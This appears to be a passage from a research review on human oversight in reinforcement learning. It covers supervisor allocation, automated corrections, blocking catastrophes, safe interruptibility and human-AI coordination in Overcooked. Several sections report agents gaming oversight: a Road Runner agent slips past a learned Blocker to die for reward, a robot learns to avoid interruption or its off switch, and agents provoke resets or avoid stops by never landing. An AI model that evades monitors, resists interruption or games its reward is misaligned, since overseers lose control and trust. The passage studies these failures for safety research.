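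At every step, the Fleet-DAgger algorithm ranks the robots and assigns free supervisors to those at the top. Robots that have failed and need a physical reset come first, followed by those with an uncertain policy, and then those likely to fail soon. Early in training, however, the algorithm leaves failed robots idle, because a robot that can barely walk will soon fall again and the supervisors can teach more by steering others. Once assigned, a supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum time (five steps in the main simulations).

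In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, this rule's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. The supervisors were trained programs that could switch between robots instantly. The learned policies showed less of an advantage. When the robots later ran for another 10,000 steps with resets but no steering, the humanoid robots completed 771 tasks, compared with 746 after training with randomly assigned supervisors. Robot hands turning a cube completed 6,033 tasks, compared with 7,360 after random assignment. Some of the rule's advantage during training therefore probably came from keeping the robots working rather than from teaching them more.

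The advantage was small on four real robot arms that pushed blocks while two people supervised them. Hoque and colleagues suggest that human inconsistency was part of the reason. If two pushes are equally good, a person may choose either, and a policy trained on both choices becomes uncertain where it needs no help.

### Replacing the operator's corrections

GUIDE trained a network to take over from a participant who had been scoring the agent. Several systems from 2026 similarly reduce the need for robot operators, either by automating their corrections or by teaching the robot to avoid situations that require correction.

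AutoSERL, described in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), corrects a robot arm using geometric rules and a recording of one successful attempt. The program compares the arm's position with a section of the recorded path, and this section moves forward as the attempt goes on. If the arm is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the section, and that point lies ahead, the program moves the arm towards it. If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 steps while touching the object, the program moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot succeeds with fewer than 10 corrections in an attempt, the program stops correcting it. In a drawer-opening test without this stopping rule, performance peaked and then declined.

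AutoSERL's policies succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each of six tasks, including inserting plugs and hanging up a spoon. SERL, the same kind of learner without human corrections, had 20 demonstrations and the same training time but succeeded at most 20 times on any task. In these tests, though, the robot already held the object and always began from the same position.

UniIntervene decides when to step in by tracking progress. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, first train a value estimate $V$ on recordings of successful and failed attempts, so that it rises from about 0 at the start of a successful attempt to 1 at the end. They then measure how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate:

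$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i\,\big(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the change in value over one step. A network learns to estimate $R_t$, and the program intervenes when the estimate is zero or higher. Suppose an arm has been pressing a plug against the wall beside a socket for eight steps, with its value stuck at 0.3. The formula gives about 0.02, so the program intervenes. If the value had been rising by 0.01 per step, the formula would give about −0.02 and the robot would continue. The eight operators in the Q-OIL study also tended to take over when progress levelled off or reversed.

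To choose a correction, UniIntervene searches a memory of earlier attempts for the situation most like the current one. It takes a better state from later in that attempt as the target, and a separate policy moves the robot towards it. On five tasks with a real arm, such as folding a towel and inserting a memory module, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6% with UniIntervene. The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but that is only seven more successes in 100 attempts, which could be due to chance.

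UniIntervene's correction system stays fixed while the robot's policy improves. In the follow-up, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, a scheduler learns during training which of three controllers to use:

- the robot's own policy
- trajectory correction, which steers the robot back towards a demonstrated path
- CodePolicy, a program that combines movements and gripper actions based on where it locates the objects

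The scheduler learns by a form of Q-learning. Its reward is the task's reward minus a small penalty for using the two assisted controllers. If assistance works well early on, the scheduler could keep choosing it and never test whether the robot still needs it. The system therefore tests the robot without automatic help for short periods, which it lengthens as the robot passes more tests.

Lin and colleagues compared four systems on five tasks, with 60 test attempts per task:

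| System | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

On a ring-moving task, the robot's own policy controlled 36% of steps early in training and 91% by the end. When fixed probabilities replaced the learned scheduler, success on this task fell from 88% to 75%.

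These savings depend heavily on how readily the operator helps in the comparison method. On a whiteboard-wiping task, HIL-SERL's operator controlled 30.5% of steps in the first UniIntervene paper and 63.1% in the second, although both papers came from the same research group and used the same model of arm. UniIntervene's figure was 10.9% both times, so it cut human control relative to HIL-SERL by 64% in the first paper and 83% in the second.

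WHIRL leaves corrections to the operator but tries to make them unnecessary. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. It also predicts whether the operator will take over at the next step. During training, the policy shifts towards actions with a high value of

$$J = \hat r - \hat d - 0.4\,\hat p - u$$

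where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\hat d$ the probability that the attempt will end, $\hat p$ the probability of a takeover, and $u$ the disagreement among five versions of the model. RLIF also penalises takeovers, but does so through the reward, which affects the value of every earlier step. WHIRL keeps them out of the value estimates so that an operator's habits don't distort the robot's estimate of success.

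Yin and colleagues tested WHIRL with a 16-joint robot hand. On five tasks, its success rate was 17 to 30 percentage points higher than the same system's without the world model. Human effort fell most in opening a drawer, where the operator's share of steps dropped 84%, from 11.3% to 1.8%. These figures cover only the last five attempts in training. Each method had only one training run per task, with a single operator who knew which method was running.

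The operator took over only when the robot was about to leave its permitted area or had lost its grip on the object. A program could check the first condition from the robot's position, so the world model is mainly useful for anticipating the second. With a more cautious operator, the model would learn to avoid different situations and might need recalibrating.

### Are people the bottleneck?

The argument for automating corrections is that relying on people limits how much robots can train. Liu and colleagues provide a direct test of this for a single robot, because they measured how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL each needed to reach 50 successes in 50 attempts. Removing the operator saved no time on three of the six tasks. Learning to insert a USB plug took 6 minutes with HIL-SERL and 8 with AutoSERL, and learning to open a drawer took 45 minutes with both. On the three hanging tasks, AutoSERL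 saved between 15 and 35 minutes. HIL-SERL's longest run was 70 minutes, so a lab training one robot on one task would save little more than an hour of someone's time by automating corrections, and setting up the automation could easily take longer.

The claim is more convincing for large fleets. When Hoque and colleagues assigned one simulated supervisor to 100 walking robots, the robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them. But adding supervisors soon stopped helping, and 50 achieved about the same as 25.

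UniIntervene++ gives a different reason to doubt that people are the bottleneck. HIL-SERL's operator controlled 54% of the training steps, while with UniIntervene++, people and programs together controlled 56%. The robot still needed help about as often, but the help came from software. On the ring and towel tasks, the robot never succeeded after training without CodePolicy, which suggests that training is limited by the supply of good corrections, whether they come from people or programs. CodePolicy also contains knowledge that HIL-SERL's operator supplied by hand, such as when to open the gripper and try again.

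Each system still depends on people in ways that its share of human-controlled steps doesn't capture:

| System | Human input before training | Human input during training | Failures it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSERL | One demonstration with two recovery points | Labelling success | Failures that the arm's position doesn't reveal |
| UniIntervene | Recordings of earlier attempts and corrections | Takeovers when automatic recovery isn't enough | Situations unlike any in its memory, or misjudged progress |
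| UniIntervene++ | Demonstrations and a task-specific CodePolicy | Emergency takeovers | Failures caused by misjudging where an object is |
| WHIRL | 15 to 30 demonstrations | Ordinary takeovers | Subtle loss of contact, which its tests didn't cover |

AutoSERL can miss a failed grasp. In one attempt at the ring task, the gripper closed without catching the ring. AutoSERL moved the arm back to the demonstrated path and, because the arm was in the right place, carried on with an empty gripper. UniIntervene++ opened the gripper and tried again.

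Someone also has to unfold the towel, pull out the plug or put the ring back before the next attempt, unless a lab automates these resets too. Fleet-DAgger's "return on human effort" metric includes the time supervisors spend on physical resets after a failure, but the share of steps under human control does not.

Emergency takeovers are the hardest part of human participation to remove. UniIntervene++ took 131 minutes to learn the ring task, and the operator controlled the robot for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. These takeovers came mostly early in training, when the untrained policy could move the robot into unsafe positions. The operator had to be watching beforehand to catch those moments, and could have left the robot alone only if a program could have recognised the danger and stopped it in time.

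## Blocking harmful actions during training

Some mistakes are too harmful to allow even once, so an operator had to keep watching even UniIntervene++'s arm. Reinforcement learning has no built-in way to avoid the first such mistake. In Q-learning, the estimated value of driving off a cliff starts out like that of any other action and falls only after the agent has driven off.

A neural network can learn to avoid similar cliffs, but it usually has to fall many times first. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a standard agent to collect apples in a simulated arena with open edges. Even in the best case, it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. The penalty for each fall was 1 point, and when the researchers tried penalties of 5 and 10, training no longer settled on a good policy.

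### A veto on every move

A person can instead stop a dangerous action before it reaches the environment. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Trial without Error*. At each step, an overseer sees the game and the agent's proposed action. If that action would be catastrophic, the overseer replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. The overseer only has to prevent the accident, whereas an operator who takes over a robot usually also shows it a better way to do the task.

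The program stores every proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it. It then trains a classifier, the Blocker, to make the same decisions. When the Blocker does well on held-out examples, the overseer leaves and the game speeds up to its normal rate. The Blocker checks the agent's actions for as long as the agent runs. Because missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a safe move, the researchers first set the Blocker to block far too many actions, then relaxed it until the agent could learn the game.

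Saunders and Sastry did the overseeing themselves, for about four hours in Pong and up to four and a half in the other games. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so they chose one for each:

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
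| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | More than 10,000 (5 per 1,000 frames) | 1 per 10,000 frames |

All three can be avoided at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier.

In another experiment, a person blocked the agent's catastrophic moves at first. Later, the agent could make these moves but lost points for each one. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain, yet the agent never stopped entering the forbidden zone.

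To find out why, they counted how often a trained agent still tried to enter the zone with the Blocker in place. It tried about once in 80 episodes. Making it always choose its most probable action didn't help, but when the researchers also switched off learning, the attempts stopped. This points to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. As the agent gets better at avoiding the zone, it has fewer recent examples of being blocked to learn from. Its probability of making a forbidden move swung between one in a billion and 0.3, so a safe record early in training didn't justify removing the Blocker.

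### How the agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and collects birdseed. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of Level 1, where points are easier to get than on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker had probably been trained on too few examples like this to detect the danger, and the agent began dying almost as often as agents without oversight.

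Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 2 per 1,000 frames to 1 per 10,000, which is a fiftieth of the rate without oversight but still about 100 deaths per million frames.

A classifier that makes one mistake in 10,000 on ordinary play can do much worse against an agent that benefits from the classifier's mistakes. Random exploration eventually finds a harmful action that the classifier misses, and the reward then reinforces it. In Pong, the Blocker still worked against an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, but "too close to the bottom" is a much simpler rule than "about to die".

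### The cost of watching

The overseer's time depends on how long each observation takes to check, how many observations it takes to see one attempted catastrophe, and how many catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 observations and 120 catastrophes. Their product is about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours, close to the four hours the researchers report.

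The total was this small because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, attempts became so rare that $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take $0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120$ seconds, or 111 days without a break, so overseeing a more careful agent takes more human time.

For Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues imagined treating every fatal fall from a ledge as a catastrophe. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. They estimated that a human would have to watch for at least a year. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the rate for Pong, it would take two and a half years.

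One suggested remedy is to let the person rest while the agent is far from danger. But the program that decides when to call the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, a much stricter requirement than ThriftyDAgger has to meet for calling an operator. Another remedy is to make the agent seek out catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them.

### When stopping the agent changes what it learns

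Blocking can also teach the agent something nobody intended. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted the boxes brought in. An agent with more options might learn to disable the off switch.

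Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, so that it doesn't look like part of the task. In the simplest case, the agent's behaviour becomes

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a|s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{stop}}(a|s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ is the policy it follows when interrupted, such as standing still. The probability of a call to interrupt the agent in state $s$ is $I(s)$, and the probability that the call takes effect is $\theta_t$.

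The agent is safely interruptible if it still learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will ever interrupt it again. Formally, for any choice of $I$ and $\pi_{\text{stop}}$, there must be some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\right] = 0$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, interruptions included. $V^{*}$ is the value of behaving optimally from then on without interruptions, and $V^{\pi}$ is the value of following the agent's own policy.

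Q-learning meets this definition because its update takes a maximum over actions. Suppose the operator forces the robot to take a "shut down" action when it rains. The zero reward affects the estimate for shutting down, not the one for carrying the box. When the robot updates its estimate for going outside, it uses the value of the best action there, which is still carrying the box. If we ignore discounting and later rewards, that estimate stays at 1.

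Standard Sarsa updates its estimate using the action that actually comes next, which is a shutdown half the time, so the estimate falls to 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change, Safe Sarsa, which draws the next action in the update from the agent's own policy, whether or not the operator let the agent act.

This works only if the program records the action that was carried out. If it stored "carry box" with the zero reward from a shutdown, a Q-learning agent would also learn to stay indoors. Saunders and colleagues deliberately do something similar by assigning the penalty to the action the agent proposed. Their agent is supposed to learn from being blocked, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

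### What the theorem leaves out

The proof assumes a finite environment in which every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent. It also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Interruptions that always worked could prevent this, so the stop command must sometimes fail. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance of failure is $c/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits to a state. With $c=1$, one stop in a hundred would still fail after 10,000 visits. A smaller $c$ lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, so the theorem can't justify training an agent where it could make a mistake that must never happen.

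Other algorithms respond differently to interruptions. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) show that methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward, including evolutionary ones, have an incentive to avoid or defeat interruptions. An algorithm can be on-policy and still ignore interruptions, as one version of Sarsa does. A drawback of ignoring changes to actions is that an agent that can't tell an operator's override from a broken motor won't learn to protect the motor.

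Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled stops as an open problem. A robot that shuts down at 2 a.m. every night, for example, should plan for this and put down what it is carrying. Their analysis also assumes that the agent perceives its surroundings correctly. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) shows that if an adversary can create dangerous situations, designers have to accept a lower chance that the agent learns the best policy in exchange for a better chance that it escapes them.

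Some algorithms deliberately teach the agent to avoid being stopped, as RLIF does by penalising takeovers. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show how this can go wrong in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. A simulated overseer stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the lander learned to avoid every stop by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. Their own method penalises both stops and departures from the agent's starting policy, and with it the lander learned to land. The method depends on the starting policy containing some knowledge of the task, and they haven't tested it with human overseers.

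### Asking about accidents that haven't happened

People can also judge dangerous behaviour in an imagined environment. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced this method, ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. A network learns to predict the result of each action. The program uses this network to generate short episodes, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The agent acts in the real environment only after a reward model has learned from these labels.

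The program looks for episodes where the reward model's prediction is uncertain, very high or very low, and for episodes unlike any the person has labelled. Episodes with high predicted reward can expose an exploit like the one in Road Runner before any agent has used it.

In a simple navigation task with a trap, ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models learned only from real behaviour failed 75% of the time. The test strongly favoured ReQueST, because training started far from the trap and the other agents almost never encountered it. A simulated user provided the labels, and the predictive network learned from random exploration, which could cause accidents in a real environment.

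Rahtz and colleagues replaced both with people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the apple arena while trying to avoid its edges, which gave the network about 10 million frames to learn from. For the reward model, contractors spent another 10 hours drawing curves over imagined clips to show how good each moment was.

Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and all of those falls were contractors' mistakes. The trained agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three. In another arena, where the distance between two blocks set the reward, the standard agent pushed the blocks apart instead of collecting apples, and only ReQueST's agent could do the task.

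The 170 hours are far more than Saunders and Sastry spent on Pong, but many people can explore at once, and nobody has to react within a second. The method requires people who can explore safely and recognise danger. It also works less well when harm comes without warning signs, as when a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor lets go.

### Stop buttons in 2026

Robot researchers still rely mainly on a person who can stop the machine. In UniIntervene++, Deng and colleagues exclude this override from the controllers their scheduler chooses from, so the scheduler can't learn to switch it off. The override still affects training, because the person's actions go into the demonstration buffer and a safety failure shortens the robot's next period without automatic help.

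*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) limits intervention more strictly. The installer steps in only when the robot is about to do something unsafe or hard to recover from, and leaves merely clumsy moves alone. The replay buffer stores the action the robot actually carried out, as Q-learning requires. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), a person can declare an attempt a failure and force a reset, which protects the hardware but can also bias learning. If the agent loses a point at every step, it loses fewer points when an attempt ends early, so it may learn to provoke resets.

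These systems reduce risk but do not guarantee safety. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that neither an operator's judgment nor a learned rule for requesting help has been shown to catch every unsafe state. It also warns against counting the same intervention as a safety measure, as training data and as evidence of the robot's independence.

Theoretical work offers stronger guarantees, but with serious drawbacks. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design an agent that expects high rewards, treats anything unfamiliar as a possible disaster, and hands control to a trusted mentor when its expectations drop. The mentor needs to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. They prove that the agent won't cause any sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor does, so it avoids any disaster of this kind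 that its mentors avoid.

The agent is an ideal that no computer can run exactly. It also hands over control at random times to learn from its mentors. These periods become rarer, but on the schedule used in the proof, with a discount rate of 0.99, mentors would still control about 70% of steps after a million steps, or more than a day of training at ten steps per second.

Even a stop command that always works can be dangerous if the machine can't stop safely. In *PAKT* (2026), the operator holds down a button to pause the policy and guide the robot arm by hand. The controller first resets its target to the arm's current position to avoid a sudden jerk, but this doesn't guarantee a limit on the force. A humanoid robot may fall if it freezes mid-stride. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) simulates emergency stops from many positions and trains a network to predict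 the probability that the robot will come to rest safely.

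## People as partners of a learning agent

A person can also change what an agent learns by working on the same task, without scoring, steering or stopping the agent. In the maze whose door stays open only while someone stands on a plate, the agent's value estimates come to depend on the participant's habits. Most research on such partnerships uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Both cooks earn 20 points per delivery, however they divide the work.

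### How agents learn habits that people don't share

Researchers often train game-playing agents through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This has produced agents that beat human experts at Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play works less well for cooperation. In its competitive example, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In its cooperative example, the agent expects 8 points from a perfect partner and gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

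Two perfect players can still fail together if they have learned different conventions. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) study this with a small game in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. A red and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid, each three moves from both a green square at the top and another at the bottom. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 3 points for every step on which the two occupy different green squares. Over 100 steps, each agent earns $97 \times 2 - 3$, or 191 points, if they go to different squares, and loses 100 if they go to the same one.

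Suppose that early in training, blue happens to go up 60% of the time. Red then earns about 75 points on average by going down and 16 by going up, so it learns to go down more often. That makes going up better for blue, and soon red always goes down and blue always goes up. In another training run, blue may happen to go down more often at first, and the two may end up with red always going up and blue always going down. If red from the first run meets blue from the second, both go down and lose 100 points.

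Red could avoid this by waiting one step to see which way blue goes, and would lose only 3 points by doing so. But in self-play blue always goes up, so waiting only loses points, and training removes it. If half of all human partners go up and half go down, an agent that never waits will average 45.5 points with them instead of 188.

### Training with an imitation of a person

Carroll and colleagues tried to solve this problem by giving the agent a more humanlike partner during training. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, trained a network to copy the players, and trained an agent to cook with that network. This model of human play was crude, and sometimes walked into its partner repeatedly until a hand-written rule made it take a random step.

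Sixty people recruited on Mechanical Turk then played in all five kitchens, each with one of three kinds of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than both the agent trained by self-play and the one trained with a population of other agents. In the other two kitchens, it scored about the same as the better of those two agents. SHARPIE's developers rebuilt this study.

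The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people adapted to the agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the self-play agents acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept colliding with people who went the other way until those people gave up. In a cramped kitchen, people learned which route the agent took when carrying soup and kept out of its way. The human model never changed its behaviour, so an agent trained with it had no chance to learn that partners can adapt.

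They also considered whether the human model helped only because its erratic behavior exposed the agent to more varied situations, in which case any sufficiently varied training might work as well.

### Varied partners and varied kitchens

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found support for this explanation in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved three versions of each: untrained, half as good as the final version, and fully trained. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to cook with all of them, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. The partners differ in their conventions because the agents were trained separately, and in skill because each agent was saved at three stages.

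In an online study, 114 people played 20 one-minute episodes with various agents. They delivered the most soup with the Fictitious Co-Play agent and preferred it to the alternatives, including an agent trained with a model of human play. That model had little data to learn from, though, because the researchers recorded only five games per kitchen and split them between two models. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also needed unskilled partners during training. When it trained only with fully trained partners, its deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per episode, and it also did worse with the participants.

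Partners who vary in skill and convention may still all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, a 2023 paper on human preferences in Overcooked, describes a person who wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) creates variety by looking for training partners that cooperate badly with one another. Of the four agents tested with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, only the one this method produced scored higher than an expert human partner did with the same people.

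Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen instead of the partner, training their agent only with itself in kitchens drawn from a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ layouts. Carroll and colleagues had suggested this kind of experiment six years earlier. In the game with the green squares, randomising the positions makes a rule like "red goes up" useless, so the agents have to learn something more general. An agent trained this way earned about 186 of the possible 191 points with unfamiliar partners on a layout it had never seen.

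The second case study that Carvalho and colleagues use to demonstrate NiceWebRL paired people with trained agents. Eighty participants each played in one of two kitchens and rated each partner immediately after playing with it. The agent trained across kitchens scored higher with people than the Fictitious Co-Play agent, but lower than an agent trained with E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner makes random moves and the agent learns to predict them. Participants still rated the cross-kitchen agent as more adaptive and less frustrating than the E3T agent, and they collided with it least.

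Jha and colleagues suggest that the cross-kitchen agent got out of people's way even when this lost points. E3T also had an advantage in the score comparison because it had trained in the test kitchens, which the cross-kitchen agent had never seen. In 100 other new kitchens, E3T and Fictitious Co-Play agents scored no points with unfamiliar artificial partners.

Scores in the original kitchens may therefore be a poor measure of cooperation in general. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original game is inadequate for comparing how well agents coordinate with new partners, and adds kitchens with several ingredients where a cook can see only nearby squares.

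### Twenty episodes with a frozen partner

All these agents respond to what a person does, but interacting with that person does not change their policies. McDonald and Gonzalez used such an agent to study how people's performance changes with practice. They trained it by self-play in a copy of Carroll and colleagues' cramped kitchen, then used Multi-User Gymnasium to pair it with participants for 20 episodes each. In a separate study, pairs of people played together for 20 episodes. After excluding people who were inactive or had left the page, the researchers had 23 participants with an artificial partner and 18 human pairs.

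Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode, considerably more than an agent paired with a person. Human pairs improved steadily over the 20 episodes, while the pairs with an agent showed no significant change. McDonald and Gonzalez explain that the agent can do most of the work alone, so its skill hides whatever the person is learning. Two people have to develop a shared strategy from scratch, and their scores rise as they do.

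The agent's skill may be hiding people's progress, but that can't be the whole explanation, because human-agent pairs did worse than two agents together and so had room to improve. Perhaps people learned to cook better but couldn't get the agent to change a habit that held both of them back. The two groups also came from separate recruitment rounds, so they may have differed in other ways. Pairing people with a less skilled frozen agent could test whether the agent's skill is hiding their progress. If it is, scores should then rise over the episodes.

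One advantage of a frozen partner for research is that any lasting change in how the pair works together must begin with the person, because the agent's policy never changes. In this study, people gradually took over more of the deliveries and left more of the other work to the agent, although the total stayed the same. The design can't show whether two learners would settle on a division of labour or keep changing roles in response to each other. It also can't show whether an agent would learn anything useful from the person's new habits.

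McDonald and Gonzalez ran a similar study with a volleyball game, in which the players were opponents. Neither group improved much over 30 points. Rallies lasted longer when one player was the agent, because it reliably returned the ball.

### Teaching agents in a simulated house

DeepMind used people's interactions with its agents to train better ones. The agents acted in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house where a person (the setter) gives instructions or asks questions and another player (the solver) tries to respond. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes the first stage, in which the agent learned by imitating human solvers. Imitation came first because starting from random behaviour would have required an enormous number of interactions, and people are more willing to keep talking to an agent that has some basic competence.

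In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) then let people, called setters, talk to this agent for five minutes at a time. Setters either chose their own requests or followed a general prompt, such as asking the other player to hand them something. In some sessions, a second person watched and took control of the agent's body when it was failing.

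Other people later watched recordings and marked the moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. For instance, if the setter had asked for a tissue roll in the bathtub, they might mark picking up the roll as progress and dropping it as a mistake. They made about 5.1 million marks on nearly 365,000 episodes, some of which were between two people. At five minutes each, those episodes total about 30,000 hours.

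Asking which of two recordings was better would have been difficult, because the conversations and tasks were too different. Abramson and colleagues instead treated each mark as a comparison between two moments in the same episode. A mark of progress between times $t$ and $t'$ means that the later moment is better. A network learns a utility $U$, a number for how well things are going given everything seen and said so far, so that

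$$P(\text{later moment is better}) = \sigma\big(U(x_{\le t'}) - U(x_{\le t})\big)$$

Here $x_{\le t}$ is the episode up to time $t$, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to moments instead of clips. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t})$$

Rewarding an agent for changes in utility reduces the danger of positive circuits, in which the agent repeats a loop of actions to collect praise. If picking up a roll raises the utility from 0 to 1, the agent receives a reward of 1. If it then drops the roll and the utility returns to 0, it loses that point, so repeating the cycle gains nothing. Some danger remains, because the network could assign a higher utility to the second pick-up than to the first.

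The agent didn't learn while people were talking to it. Abramson and colleagues considered reinforcement learning too unstable to use in live conversation, and thought it needed too much data. Instead, they recreated the house from a recorded episode and replayed the setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. The replayed setter couldn't answer a question or react to a mistake, so the agent couldn't easily learn to hold a conversation.

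The training worked well for tasks that depended on movement. When people talked to the new agent live, they judged 89% of the interactions successful, about 93% of the rate for human solvers. The new agent did better and finished tasks sooner than the agent trained by imitation alone, though it improved less at answering questions than at following instructions. Agents trained on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but poorly with people.

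To test whether the process could be repeated, the researchers had people ask the agent to build towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a better one, then collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent and trained again. The second agent outperformed the first and scored higher than people did. Because the second round also increased the total amount of data, the experiment can't show how much it helped to collect judgments on the improved agent. In the terms used earlier, this is periodic labelling on a very large scale, and people's requests also become part of the environment.

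### Adapting to each other in one session

Some recent agents adapt during a session without changing their weights. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with a memory, so the agent can take a partner's earlier behaviour into account. It first trains a set of adaptive partners to respond to agents with fixed habits, then freezes these partners and trains the final agent to work with them.

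In the game with the green squares, a partner trained this way would wait to see where the other player went. Two such partners would both wait, so the final agent has to learn to go first. In a version of Overcooked with three possible recipes, the final agent also committed to a recipe before its simulated partner in about 80% of episodes, compared with 23 to 46% for agents trained by other methods. Agents that learned at the same time as their partners succeeded in every episode with those partners, but in only 19% with partners they had not trained with.

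Twenty-five people then played two rounds of five episodes with the NestRL agent and two with PACE, another agent designed to adapt. Teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52% with PACE. Success rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. The difference may come mostly from the partners each agent trained with. When Biswas and colleagues trained PACE with adaptive partners too, its success with simulated partners rose from 56% to 83%, about the same as NestRL's, but they didn't test that version with people.

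In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), people recruited online played three four-minute rounds, each with a different agent, one of which infers its partner's strategy. The researchers also replaced a simulated partner halfway through an episode to see whether the agent would adjust. Changing agents every four minutes makes comparisons easier but gives each person and agent little time to develop habits together.

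More time may not help an agent that uses it poorly. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents meant to adapt from memory, comparing their average return in the first 20 and last 20 episodes of a series. The average gain was small for every method.

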